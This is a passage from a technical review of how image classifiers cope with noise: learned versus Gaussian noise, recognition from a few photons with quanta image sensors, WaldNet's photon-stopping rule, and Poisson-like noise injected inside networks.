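| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian, five strengths | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Learned noise | 0.35 | 0.25 |

For the original ResNet-50, learned noise needed only 16% of the power of Gaussian noise to cause a mistake. Uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value within a range, needed almost exactly the same power as Gaussian noise, as the flat-boundary theory predicts.

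The learned noise must have differed in some other way. The generator could not link neighbouring pixels, but it could link the three colour values within a pixel. If all three rose and fell together, the noise in their average would have three times the variance of independent colour noise with the same total power. For a network that relied mainly on light and dark, this would explain a factor of three in the sixfold difference in power. Rare, large specks might also contribute.

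Training on the five Gaussian strengths more than tripled the Gaussian noise that ResNet-50 could tolerate, but raised its tolerance of learned noise only from 0.04 to 0.06. Training with Gaussian noise can therefore transfer well to shot noise but poorly to another kind of independent pixel noise.

Rusak and colleagues closed most of this gap by training the classifier and the generator in turn. Half of each batch was clean, 30% carried noise from the current generator, and 20% carried noise from earlier versions so that the classifier would remain able to handle it. They also regularly replaced the generator with a new one to keep it from settling on one pattern. The resulting classifier scored 66% under shot noise and 51.1% over all 15 corruptions. Its good result under shot noise again came from training on noise that did not depend on the brightness of the picture.

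In another version, the generator could link pixels within a 3 × 3 block. Accuracy on pictures with artificial snow was then 39%, compared with 36% for the version without these links and 33% for the original network. Accuracy under shot noise was 64%, so the wider range of patterns did not help there.

### Recognition from a few photons

Studies of very dark scenes test more directly how much usable information remains. Gnanasambandam and Chan trained networks on simulated pictures with an average of 0.25 to 4 photons per pixel (*Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors*, 2020). A quanta image sensor can count single photons because its read noise is very low. They simulated it with read noise of about 0.25 electrons per pixel, compared with 2 electrons for a conventional sensor.

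Their photon level is an average over the scene, whereas a benchmark's peak count is the expected count for a white pixel. Dividing the average by the mean brightness of the pictures gives the peak count. The table uses ImageNet's mean of 0.449 and gives the SNR for a pixel of average brightness, leaving out rounding and electrons released by heat.

| Average photons per pixel | Equivalent peak count | SNR, quanta sensor | SNR, conventional sensor | Share of variance from read noise, conventional sensor |
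|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 89% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.39 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 4 | 8.9 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 50% |

At one photon per pixel, shot noise accounts for 94% of the variance in the quanta sensor, so the noise depends strongly on brightness. In the conventional sensor, read noise accounts for 80% of the variance, so the noise is closer to Gaussian with a fixed variance. A fixed-variance model therefore suits raw data from the conventional sensor fairly well in very dim light, but not raw data from the quanta sensor.

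Comparing peak counts understates the difference between these pictures and ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C draws a separate count for each colour, so its level 5, with a peak count of 3, averages about four photons per pixel across the three colours. The simulated sensor measures only one colour at each pixel, so one photon per pixel is about a quarter of the light in ImageNet-C's strongest shot noise.

Gnanasambandam and Chan trained their classifier, the "student", using a second network, the "teacher", which had already learned from clean pictures and did not change further. The student received a noisy version of each picture and learned both to give the correct label and to produce internal features like those the teacher produced from the clean version. For each layer, a penalty measured the average squared difference between the two sets of features. The teacher was not needed after training.

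They compared this method with three others that remove noise before or during classification, all using the VGG-16 network design for the classifier. On a set of ten dog breeds, their method was consistently more accurate at the photon levels they tested. With the same classifier, the quanta sensor gave better results than the conventional one, as expected from the SNRs in the table. They also used a prototype quanta sensor to photograph pictures on a screen, and report successful classification at one photon per pixel or lower.

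Recognition at this level is possible because a network can combine many poor measurements. With 0.25 photons per pixel, about 78% of pixels of average brightness record no photons. A uniform patch of 10 × 10 such pixels still collects 25 photons on average, giving it an SNR of 5 before read noise. Large areas of light and dark therefore remain detectable after single-pixel detail is lost.

However, the task is much easier than ImageNet-C. Both datasets have ten categories, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The information that separates ten animals may not be enough to separate the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet-C.

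Chen and Perona (2016), in *Seeing into Darkness*, approached dim light as a question of when to stop collecting photons. Their system repeatedly estimates the probability of each category from the photons counted so far. It compares the leading category with all the others combined by calculating

S = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability of the leading category. If S exceeds a chosen threshold τ, the system gives its answer, and otherwise it collects more light. If the probabilities are accurate, the error rate is at most 1/(1 + e^τ), or about 4.7% for τ = 3. A higher threshold makes mistakes rarer but requires more photons.

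The same network has to handle both very small and fairly large photon counts. Chen and Perona first considered a separate network for each light level, which would take a lot of computation to train and a lot of storage. Their alternative, WaldNet, adjusts the filters in its first layer to the exposure time. They report that, in simulations based on standard datasets, WaldNet was about as accurate as ordinary systems while using less than 0.1% of the photons in a conventional picture.

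Chen and Perona put a conventional picture at 10,000 to 100,000 photons per pixel, so 0.1% of that is 10 to 100. In their equations, photons per pixel means the count at white, which would make these figures directly comparable with benchmark peak counts, but they also describe it as an average over the scene. If it is an average, the equivalent peak counts for CIFAR-10 are about twice as high, at 21 to 210. Either way, the range includes the peak count of 50 at CIFAR-10-C's strongest level and extends well below it.

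WaldNet's photon counts vary from picture to picture, because the system classifies easy pictures early and collects light for longer on difficult ones. A benchmark, by contrast, gives every picture the same peak count. So a typical count of 10 for WaldNet would not mean that it could reach the same accuracy if every exposure stopped at 10.

### Noise inside a network

Researchers can also add noise to a network's internal signals while leaving the picture clean. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) did this in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, using networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. This stage uses fixed filters that respond to stripes and edges of particular widths and orientations. Each unit's output, called its activation, indicates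 how strongly its pattern is present.

Dapello and colleagues added one of two kinds of random noise to these activations. Gaussian noise had the same variance in every unit. Poisson-like noise, which resembles the variability of real nerve cells, was drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance equal to the unit's activation. A unit with an activation of 4 therefore received noise with a standard deviation of 2, and a unit with an activation of 0 received none.

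The Poisson-like noise has the same variance function as shot noise, but it depends on the strength of a pattern instead of the brightness of a pixel. A bright, blank wall has no stripes or edges, so the filters respond weakly and receive little noise, although shot noise in the picture would be strong there.

The tests measured resistance to worst-case perturbations. On ImageNet, Dapello and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 with this first stage, one with Poisson-like noise and one with Gaussian noise. The Gaussian version was only marginally less robust, and they concluded that noise need not be Poisson-like to improve robustness.

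The difference between the two kinds of noise was clearer in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers varied the strength of each noise and always trained and tested the network at the same strength. As Gaussian noise increased, accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. With Poisson-like noise, it rose and then levelled off, so accuracy depended less on the exact strength.

The rise has a geometric explanation. Noise turns the internal response to one picture into a cloud of possible responses. If the cloud is wide enough, the response to a slightly altered picture falls inside it, and later layers cannot easily distinguish the two responses. Stronger noise hides larger alterations, but it also makes the clouds of different categories overlap. Dapello and colleagues measured both effects with each kind of noise.

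They suggest that Poisson-like noise does less harm at high strengths because its variance depends on each unit's activation, while Gaussian noise has the same variance everywhere. Most units in this network are silent or nearly silent for any one picture. Strong Gaussian noise can make them look active, but Poisson-like noise leaves the silent ones at zero, much as shot noise leaves the black background of an MNIST digit clean. The pattern of silent units could then still help identify the object.

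However, the two strength scales are not directly comparable. Dapello and colleagues set the Gaussian noise by its standard deviation, σ, and the Poisson-like noise by r, the ratio of its variance to the activation. The average activation was about 0.42, so the two have equal noise power when r = σ²/0.42. A Gaussian σ of 1 corresponds to an r of about 2.4, and a σ of 4 to an r of about 38. The levelling-off is evidence of greater tolerance only if the tests of Poisson-like noise reached the power at which Gaussian noise became harmful.
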